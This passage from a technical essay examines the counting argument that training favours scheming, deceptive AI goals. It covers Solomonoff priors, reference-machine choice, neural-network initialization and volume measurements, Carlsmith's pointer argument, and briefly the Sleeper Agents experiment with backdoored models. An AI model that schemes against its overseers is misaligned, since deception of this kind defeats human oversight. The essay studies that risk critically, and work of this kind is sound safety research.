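| Share of continuations that work (h) | Deceptive weight | Deceptive ÷ aligned |
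|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2¹² | 256 |
| 1/16 | 1/2¹⁶ | 16 |
| 1/256 | 1/2²⁰ | 1 |
| 1/4,096 | 1/2²⁴ | 1/16 |
| 1/16,384 | 1/2²⁶ | 1/64 |

Hubinger's conditions on a, l and b therefore allow any ratio from 1/64 to 256. The argument holds if h is near 1, as the set-up assumes, and fails if h is below 1/256. The aligned objective has no corresponding uncertainty because its program is complete after 20 bits and later bits cannot invalidate it, whereas the machine still has to read a deceptive program's next 14 bits and act on them.

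The likely value of h depends on how the machine stores objectives. Suppose the system's model of the world contains 16,384 numbered concepts, and the machine uses the next 14 bits to pick one of them to maximize, so that every 14-bit value picks out a concept. If all the concepts make workable long-term objectives, h is 1. If only 64 do, h is 1/256 and the two classes have equal weight. A concept could fail because nothing the system does affects it, or because the system can fully achieve it during training and so gains nothing by waiting.

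If the remaining bits are instead a program in an ordinary programming language, h may be tiny, because a random string of characters is rarely a valid program, let alone one that computes an objective. A more efficient code would raise h, but the machine would need instructions for reading it, which add to l. If the instructions take 6 bits, l rises from 12 to 18 and the ratio is at most 4, even if every continuation works. If they take more than 8 bits, the aligned objective has the greater weight for any value of h.

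Another commenter restated the argument, and Hubinger endorsed the new wording. In this version, l is the number of bits needed to select the long-term objectives from all possible objectives. This makes h equal to 1 by definition, but leaves open whether l is less than a. If the description of a long-term objective begins with 12 particular bits but only one in 1,024 continuations works, selecting the working ones takes the equivalent of 12 + 10 = 22 bits, which is more than 20.

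The formula also assumes that a failed continuation adds nothing to the other class. If half of the continuations give deceptive objectives and the other half give harmless objectives that earn just as much reward in training, the deceptive class weighs 128/2²⁰ and the other class weighs 1/2²⁰ + 128/2²⁰. The classes are then almost equal, even though h is 1/2. The commenter who restated the argument raised a similar problem, that many objectives might be neither exactly aligned nor deceptive and might still earn full reward, and Hubinger agreed. In the example, the aligned objective and 255 such objectives, each 20 bits long, would together weigh as much as the deceptive class even if h were 1.

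Carlsmith's doubt about the extra machinery that scheming needs applies here too. If that machinery adds 5 bits, the ratio falls from 256 to 8, and h must exceed 1/8 for deception to be favored.

None of this matters if the simplest deceptive objective is simpler than the simplest aligned one. Hubinger thinks it probably is, but assumed the opposite to make a pure counting argument. If a is 30 instead of 20, a single 26-bit deceptive objective outweighs the aligned one by 16 to 1, regardless of the other continuations. The argument is then an ordinary simplicity argument, and it depends on whether the simplest deceptive objective is in fact simpler than the simplest aligned one.

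### Why rescaling does not restore the missing weight

When h is less than 1, all the missing weight comes from the deceptive class. If h is 1/1,024, the deceptive class weighs 1/2²² and the aligned class weighs 1/2²⁰, a ratio of 1 to 4. Dividing both weights by their total gives 20% and 80%. The ratio is unchanged, so normalizing does not restore the weight lost to the 1,023 out of every 1,024 continuations that fail.

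A repair that acts separately within each branch would raise the ratio from 1/4 to 256. Suppose that whenever a continuation fails, the machine keeps the first 12 bits and draws new bits after them until it gets a working objective. The whole 1/2¹² then goes to the deceptive class. If the machine instead discards the entire string after a failure and starts again, the ratio stays at 1/4, which is smaller by a factor of 1,024. The first repair resembles normalizing at every step, and the second resembles dividing by the total.

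Hubinger's conclusion would therefore make sense if training first settled on having some long-term objective and then searched for a particular one that worked. This is not absurd, because gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a network gradually and keeps most of what it has learned. But it is a claim about the path training takes, and the count of strings does not support it. Carlsmith notes that counting and simplicity arguments both assume we can ignore this path.

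No algorithm can compute h in general on a universal machine, but finding objectives that work raises its proven lower bound. In the example, each working 26-bit objective adds 1/64 to the ratio. Finding sixty-four of them would show that the deceptive class has at least as much weight as the single aligned objective, which would be much better evidence than the observation that the bits are free.

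### What changing the reference machine can do

Even if h is 1, the ratio of 256 depends on the choice of machine. Suppose a second machine can run the first one's programs after reading a c-bit translator, and the first can run the second one's programs after reading a d-bit translator. Switching to the second machine can then divide the weight of a class by at most 2ᶜ or multiply it by at most 2ᵈ, so the ratio between two classes can change by a factor of up to 2^(c + d). If both translators take 4 bits, that factor is 256, which is just enough to cancel the advantage in the example.

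Eight bits is one character of ordinary text, and a translator between two real programming languages is far longer. This limit is a worst case, and two reasonable machines might lengthen both classes of objectives by similar amounts. But the change can be large even when the machines look alike. In the earlier CoinRun example, giving one machine a built-in word for coins changed the weight of "move right" from 8 times that of "reach the coin" to 1/32 of it, also a factor of 256.

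Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly AIXI can perform under an unlucky choice of universal Turing machine. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. They prove that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent that acts can avoid ever seeing the evidence that would correct its prior.

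The most striking example is the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing. This prior gives a large weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while AIXI does nothing, but that AIXI's reward drops to 0 forever the first time it does anything else. An agent that does nothing never gets evidence against this hypothesis, because the hypothesis and the ordinary prior make the same predictions as long as the agent does nothing.

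Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the threatening hypothesis has a weight of 1/2, and the ordinary prior has a weight of 0.005. The odds in favour of the threat stay at 100 to 1 as long as the agent obeys. Disobeying is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, so AIXI obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from obedience. This prior is still universal, since every environment that had a positive weight keeps one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the corresponding machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with about 7 extra bits.

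If the chosen behaviour predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI follows it and scores 1/3, which is worse than guessing. Any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can also come within any chosen margin of the top score on a standard measure of intelligence if the universal prior is chosen to suit it.

The other example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program on the new machine starts with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's m actions before they reach the environment. Every pattern of scrambling is equally likely, so the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does, and all behaviour is optimal. The example is relevant to this dispute because treating strings of bits equally makes the prior useless here.

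Leike and Hutter wrote about an agent's beliefs, but one of their basic constructions also applies to the goals that training produces. They show that mixing a universal prior with any other permitted hypothesis gives another universal prior. For goals, suppose a new machine first reads one bit. If the bit is 0, the machine outputs the aligned objective, and if it is 1, the machine passes the rest of the input to the old machine. The aligned objective now has a weight of slightly more than 1/2, and the deceptive class has a weight of 1/2¹³. This changes the ratio from 256 to 1 in favour of deception to more than 4,000 to 1 against it. Giving the one-bit code to a deceptive objective instead would produce the opposite result.

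Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural universal machine, which makes it hard to exclude such machines for being rigged, though Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines are unnatural. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to give each universal machine a probability based on how easily other machines can simulate it, which failed because no stable set of probabilities exists. Requiring short translators to and from a trusted machine would, as Leike and Hutter point out, only move the problem to the choice of trusted machine. It would also exclude little here, because a pair of translators that almost anyone would call short is enough to cancel an 8-bit advantage.

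A better defense of the ratio would compare the classes on several machines that people chose for reasons unrelated to this comparison. The choice of machine would hardly matter if deception had a 100-bit advantage on all of them, but it could easily decide the result if the advantage were only 8 bits.

### Whether any of this applies to networks

Belrose sees no reason to expect reasoning about Turing machines, the abstract computers used to define universal priors, to carry over to neural networks. Belrose writes that deep learning does not approximate Solomonoff's prior "in any meaningful sense". Belrose accepts that scheming might follow if that prior were the right model, and treats this as a reason to reject the model. The objection has some merit, because a typical network has a fixed number of parameters and does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs, so training does not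 directly choose between short and long programs.

Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate objective at all. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation, and a second model picks the plan that seems least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The system's stored objective is to avoid lawsuits. But if it considered an enormous number of plans, they expect it would pick ones that exploit the second model's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than elaborate schemes to prevent lawsuits. An objective inside a system can therefore be a poor guide to what the system does.

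This objection challenges an earlier step of the counting argument than h does. The quantities a, l and b do not measure anything if a network has no separate place for an objective. Hubinger concedes that dividing a network into a world model, a search procedure and an objective is not very realistic. Carlsmith defends the weaker claim that explicit goals help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and can see how the ticket gets them there. Systems that plan this way might have goals in a fairly robust sense, even without a separate place to store them.

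Hubinger responded to the complaint about Turing machines by saying that the argument was never meant to model networks. Hubinger used Solomonoff's prior to show what had gone wrong in the essay, and compared the formalism to a proof checker, which can catch invalid steps but not false assumptions. A critic in the thread replied that the symbols merely restate vague intuitions in a form that is harder to criticize. The test with h suggests that Hubinger is right about the value of the formalism, since writing the argument with a, l and b exposes the missing assumption in Hubinger's own argument.

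When asked for a more realistic prior, Hubinger said the usual choice would be a circuit prior or a speed prior. Hubinger generally prefers priors that limit total computation, so that only finitely many programs remain. Such a limit removes several of the difficulties. The weights have a finite total, and h can be calculated exactly. With a limit of 1,000 steps per program, trying all 16,384 continuations in the example would take at most about 16 million steps.

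However, the limit does not make h large. An objective whose program needs 1,001 steps now counts as a failure, and objectives about the distant future may be among the slower ones. The ratio still depends on the machine.

Hubinger also appeals to experiments. In the Sleeper Agents project, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave deceptively when they saw a trigger, then gave them safety training. In large models, the deceptive reasoning survived. Hubinger first wrote that this disproved the idea that training naturally removes deception, but after a critic challenged this, called it strong but not definitive evidence. The critic thought it was very weak evidence because the experimenters had put the deception there on purpose. Either way, the experiment tested whether existing deception lasts, while the counting argument is about how likely deception is to appear.

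The two sides are closest on what they would ideally count. Hubinger would be happy to count settings of a network's parameters, but doubts that anyone understands them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose would weight each setting by the probability that training starts from it, and would not call the result a counting argument because it doesn't assume that the possibilities are equally likely. Every setting of a network's parameters computes something, so no weight is lost to programs that never finish. But most settings compute nothing useful, so the calculation still needs a quantity like h, the share of settings with room for a long-term goal that actually contain a working one.

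## Checking whether trained networks have these problems

Before training, software sets each of a network's parameters to a random number, usually drawn from a bell curve or a fixed range. Belrose would use the weighting from this step, called random initialization, instead of Solomonoff's. This weighting is a probability distribution over networks, so its total is 1. The total would be infinite only if someone replaced this weighting with a flat one over all possible parameter values.

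### Distributions over functions and goals

Every setting of the parameters makes a network compute exactly one function, meaning a rule that gives an output for each input. A distribution over parameters therefore produces a distribution over functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, define the prior probability of a function f as

P(f) = the chance that a randomly initialized network computes f

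These probabilities add up to 1 because every random network computes some function. The probabilities of labels also add up to 1 if a rule gives each function one label, such as "goal in S", "goal in N" or "no goal". If 300 of 10,000 random networks have goals in S, 100 have goals in N, and 9,600 have no goal, the shares are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96.

The share of networks with no identified goal corresponds to the weight that semimeasures lose, and it has the same two interpretations. If those 9,600 networks really have no goal, S has three times the weight of N. If they have goals that the labelling rule can't identify, the ratio of S to N could be anything from 0.03 to 99.

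Some random networks clearly have no goal, because they output 0 for every input. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. If such a network adds no constants and every weight leading into its second layer of ReLU units is negative, its output is always 0. When each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this is 1 in 16 with two units in each layer (four weights) and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ with ten units in each layer (100 weights).

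A network processes each input in a fixed number of steps, so it always produces an output. Sampling can therefore estimate a ratio with a known margin of error in both directions, which no algorithm can do for Solomonoff's weights. With 300 networks in S and 100 in N, the true ratio is probably between 2.4 and 3.8. But sampling gives little information about rare classes. If no network out of 10,000 has a goal in S or in N, each class probably has a share below 0.03%, and their ratio could be anything.

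Computers also store each parameter with a limited number of bits, so the set of possible networks is finite. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied the extreme case where every parameter is either −1 or 1. Their smallest network has 75,958 parameters, and so 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Giving each setting the same weight produces a proper distribution. But a finite set can be weighted in many ways. About half of the positive numbers in the usual 32-bit format are below 1, so giving every stored number the same weight is very different from using a bell curve or spreading the weight evenly over a range of values.

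A proper distribution can also give some simple functions no weight. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies transformers, the networks behind most language models, that answer yes or no to a string of bits. For long enough inputs, a random transformer has probability 1 of computing a function with at least one "insensitive" input, where changing any single bit leaves the answer the same. The function "output the first bit" has no such input, because changing the first bit always changes the answer, so its probability is 0 even though its description is very short. If class N contained only functions like this one, the ratio of S to N would have a denominator of zero.

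### Infinite volume under rescaling

Researchers sometimes compare solutions by the volume of parameter space they occupy, which amounts to a flat weighting over all parameter values. The trouble with this shows up in a single ReLU unit with two weights:

output = w₂ × relu(w₁ × x)

If both weights are positive, the network's function depends only on their product k = w₁w₂, so the pairs (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (1,000, 0.001) all give the same function. The pairs with a product close to 1 form a band that extends along both axes without end and has infinite area. The band for products close to 4 also has infinite area, so the ratio of the two areas is undefined.

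Suppose no weight may exceed L. The area of a narrow band around k is then its width multiplied by ln(L²/k). A bell curve centred on 0 is a softer way to limit the weights. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, work out the formula for the same unit without the ReLU, and it gives the same ratios for positive products. The table compares bands of equal width at k = 1 and k = 4:

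| Size of L, or standard deviation of the bell curve | Area ratio with limit L | Weight ratio with the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| growing without end | tends to 1 | tends to 1 |

Two natural limits give the same answer, which is reassuring, but an artificial limit can give a different one. For example, if weights may go up to L when their product is below 2 but up to L³ when it is above 2, every pair is eventually included as L grows, yet the ratio tends to 1/3.

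The limiting answer is also a poor guide to real networks. With a bell curve of standard deviation 1, which is closer to what a developer might use for this unit, the band at k = 1 has about 38 times the weight of the band at k = 4. Removing the limit eliminates this difference and leaves a flat weighting over k, whose total is infinite.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of the point about infinite area. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, every solution sits in a low-error region of parameter space with infinite volume, provided neither of the network's two layers of weights is all zeros. The paper was responding to the idea that networks generalize well when they sit in a large region with low error.

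The proof starts with a small box of parameters around the solution, in which the error barely changes. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 2 and dividing those in the next layer by 2 moves the box without changing what the networks in it compute. If the layers have 100 and 10 weights, each move multiplies the box's volume by 2⁹⁰. If they have equal numbers of weights, the volume stays the same, but large enough moves produce infinitely many boxes that don't overlap. Either way, the total volume is infinite. Dinh and colleagues conclude that all solutions are equally flat by this measure, so it cannot show which ones generalize.

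Larger networks have more of these free directions because, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains, every hidden unit can be rescaled separately. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) notes that a bell-curve prior favors some of these rescaled settings over others, because it penalizes those in which one layer's weights are much larger than the next layer's.

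Portilheiro and colleagues modelled training as a noisy process that favours low error and small weights, then let that penalty on large weights shrink to zero. For the two-weight unit, every product of the weights ends up equally favoured, apart from the effect of the error. In networks that multiply several matrices, a preference remains for functions that squash their inputs in some directions. They add that this preference can depend on how the penalty measures the size of the weights, so the choice of limit can matter here.

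Among ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, the share that output 0 for every input tends to 1 as the preference for small weights disappears. Portilheiro and colleagues call this "heat death". A network that outputs 0 keeps doing so however large its weights become, while almost any other network with huge weights has huge outputs and a huge error. In a network with 100 parameters, making the bell curve ten times as wide multiplies the total weight given to the zero networks by 10¹⁰⁰, far more than it does for the rest. In simulations of a network with three hidden layers and no penalty, the zero networks gradually came to dominate even as the error rose.

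In this model, flattening the prior gives nearly all the weight to systems with no goal. This is a good reason to keep the actual initialization distribution in the calculation rather than treat a flat prior as a neutral simplification.

### How strongly random networks favour simple functions

Mingard and colleagues measured the distribution over functions directly in a case small enough to sample. Their functions take seven bits and return one bit, so each function can be written as a list of 128 answers. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network and estimated the complexity of each resulting function with a standard compression method.

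When the network's weights followed a narrow bell curve (a setting of 1), a function's probability fell roughly as 1/2ᴷ, where K is its complexity in bits. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, which cancels this fall, so the network's total chance of producing a function was about the same at every level of complexity.

This is the same balance that made the total infinite when every string of n bits had weight 1/2ⁿ. Here the total is finite only because a list of 128 answers can't be arbitrarily complex. A network that accepted inputs of any length could not keep this balance, because its functions could be arbitrarily complex and their probabilities must add up to 1.

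Small departures from the balance can greatly change which functions have the most weight. If probability fell as 1/2^(0.9K), functions of complexity 120 would together have 1,024 times the weight of those of complexity 20. If it fell as 1/2^(1.1K), the ratio would be reversed.

Mingard and colleagues widened the bell curve, which made random networks more likely to compute complex functions. At a width setting of 8, random networks mostly computed complex functions. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that together they were more probable. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks also did much worse on the other 64 than networks with a narrower curve when the correct function was simple. Networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects showed a similar pattern.

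In a comparison of goals, the network and bell curve together serve as the reference machine. They are a better basis than an arbitrary machine because developers choose them for reasons unrelated to the comparison, and experiments can measure their effect. But there is still no single answer for all neural networks. The same change of setting made little difference to ReLU networks.

Carlsmith suspects that one theoretical result linking probability to simplicity in networks holds only in the trivial sense of "simple", but finds the measurements more substantive. The compression method did not depend on the network's probabilities, so the experiment could have counted against a link between simplicity and probability, and the results with the wide bell curve partly did.

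### Measuring the region around a trained network

Because randomly sampling parameters won't produce a modern language model in practice, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and estimate how much of the initialization distribution lies in the surrounding region where its behaviour stays nearly the same. They pick random directions from the trained parameters, measure how far they can move in each before the network's predictions change by more than a small threshold, and use these distances to estimate the region's volume.

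They first found the infinite volumes that Dinh and colleagues had described, but with a more mundane cause. In a set of small images of handwritten digits, several pixels were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the network's behaviour. Weighting the region of parameters that give the same behaviour by the initialization distribution makes its volume finite.

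For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network this similar at random is 1 in 10^360,000,000. Multiplying that chance by nine would change the exponent by less than 1, so researchers would have to know the exponents for two regions of about this size to within about three parts in a billion to tell whether one has nine times the weight of the other.

Current estimates are nowhere near that. A few very long directions contain most of the volume, and random directions nearly always miss them, so the basic method usually underestimates it by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve the method by favouring directions in which the network is less sensitive, but they say it is still unclear how accurate the results are.

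The method can still detect large differences. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier with 3.4 million parameters normally, and trained another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. The second network ended up in a smaller region, as one would expect if failing on the separate set takes extra complexity. The difference also appeared when they measured both networks only on ordinary training images, where the networks behaved alike.

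This experiment is probably the closest yet to comparing two goals that fit the same training data. It is some evidence against the overfitting that Belrose and Pope used as their parody. It is weaker evidence about schemers, which according to Carlsmith need no separate rule for behaving badly. The estimate also covers only the region around one network, while the weight of a class of goals includes every region where a network has one of those goals.

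### Whether network priors resemble universal priors

If random networks favour simple functions, their distribution over functions might be a version of Solomonoff's prior. Recent work supports this connection more strongly in one direction than in the other.

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) shows that a universal prior contains an approximation of every suitable statistical model. Troiani and Murfet construct a program that uses coin flips to choose the model's parameters, a little more precisely at each step, and then uses more coin flips to produce data from the model. The program gives any data a probability within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's. If the program takes 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's M gives any data at least 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the probability that the program does.

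Their result also connects two measures of simplicity. The learning coefficient, from singular learning theory (a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters), effectively counts a model's parameters. It equals half the number of parameters when none are redundant and can be much smaller otherwise. In Troiani and Murfet's bound, the data's code length under M grows by at most this coefficient times the logarithm of the number of observations, plus the error of the best parameters. The theorem assumes that the parameters lie in a bounded region and have a proper prior, which excludes the infinite volumes.

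The bound shows that any function that is likely under a network prior is also fairly likely under M. A simplicity argument about training requires the reverse, that any function with a short program is likely under the network prior. This is false for transformers with long inputs, where the function "output the first bit" has a short program but is unlikely.

Lucius Bushnaq has tried to find out when the reverse might hold. In an early sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, he proposed that Bayesian learning with certain networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. A commenter objected that the standard way of replacing a sum over programs with an integral over parameters fails when many parameters are redundant, as they are in networks.

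Bushnaq's later post, *From SLT to AIT NN generalisation out of distribution*, works with volumes directly. It weights all parameters in a finite region equally and assumes that some fraction of them predict the data well. If that fraction is one in a million, Bayesian learning over the whole region does at most about 20 bits worse in total than the good ones, apart from a small tolerance. This holds even if the new data differ in kind from the old.

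Bushnaq then asks whether a network prior predicts as well as a prior over programs, apart from a fixed overhead for translating between them, but thinks this is probably false for arbitrary networks and was unable to prove it even for transformers that can write out intermediate steps. One obstacle is that unused parameters tend to interfere with the rest of the computation, whereas Hubinger's count of bit strings relied on unread bits making no difference. If a network's spare parameters must take particular values to avoid interfering, a simple goal gains less from having many of them.

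Other results are more encouraging for the comparison. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites a proof that functions a narrow network can compute take up a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter space. It also calls for tests of whether successful networks have something like a universal bias before training. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small is already a strong prior for short programs. Developers can add a preference for small weights to training, so this argument could hold even where initialization alone favours something else.

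### From initialization to training

A ratio under the initialization distribution predicts what training will produce only if training reaches members of both classes about equally easily. Suppose S has 9 times the weight of N at initialization, but gradient descent is 20 times as likely to end up in a given volume of N as in an equal volume of S. The final ratio of S to N is then 0.45.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested this on small problems. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points until each fitted its training data perfectly, and counted how often each function appeared. They report that these frequencies approximately match those expected from drawing random networks and keeping only the ones that fit. But frequencies that agree over many orders of magnitude can still be off by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse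 a ratio of nine.

Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training follows the distribution exactly, partly because training noise is stronger in some directions than in others. They find it more plausible that training roughly follows the distribution when choosing between whole regions of low error. A more sceptical comment on *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* argues that gradient descent is a completely different learning method because it only moves locally.

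Using networks with weights of −1 or 1, Pakman and colleagues estimated how accurate a typical network is on new images if it fits all its training images, and compared this with networks trained by gradient descent. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. This may explain why an earlier study with at most 32 examples found that random sampling generalized worse than gradient descent, while another with much more data found that it did about as well.

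There is also evidence that training can miss a simple solution. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reports experiments that trained networks to minimize a measure of description length. Training from random weights did not get close to the result obtained with hand-chosen weights. A goal with a short description could be similarly hard for training to reach.

### From functions to goals

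All these studies measure functions, and a function on a limited set of inputs may not reveal a goal. For example, "move right" and "reach the coin" can count as the same function on CoinRun's training levels. Adding levels with the coin away from the right end would separate them, but researchers would have to know already which situations to add.

The Pythia estimate has a similar gap. It treats networks as alike if their predictions differ little on average over 20 passages of text. A network that behaved very differently after a rare trigger could pass that test if none of the passages contained the trigger. The region around a harmless network could therefore include harmful ones, in which case the region's volume would not give the weight of either harmless or harmful networks.

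Carlsmith considers goals directly. He supposes that a network already has a model of the world and that its goal only has to point to a concept in that model. If the network already represents both pleasure and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, pursuing one instead of the other may take hardly any extra parameters, even if one concept is much more complex.

This gives a finite set of goals. Carlsmith imagines a generous 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could serve as goals. Pointing to one takes at most 50 bits on average, since each concept could have its own 50-bit string. If the simplest goal that earns full reward without scheming has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then switching to a schemer's goal saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith concludes that schemers'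 simplicity advantage is probably very small, but warns that the details could get tricky.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how simplicity affects training. If simpler goals do better only because they free up parameters for other uses, 50 parameters out of a trillion should hardly matter. Under the usual simplicity weights, however, a goal that is 50 bits shorter gets 2⁵⁰ times the weight. Carlsmith does not assume that training picks goals in proportion to such weights, and the measurements of random networks do not show that it does for pointers inside a trained model.

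A finite menu removes the problems with totals. If all 2⁵⁰ pointers have 50 bits, each weighs 1/2⁵⁰ and they add up to 1. But then no goal is simpler than any other, and the ratio between the weights of two classes equals the ratio between their numbers of concepts. If some pointers are shorter, the ratio depends on which concepts get the shorter ones. Carlsmith notes that concepts that come up often in training may be easier to turn into goals, and this would favour the intended goal and reward itself as well as some of the goals that lead to scheming.
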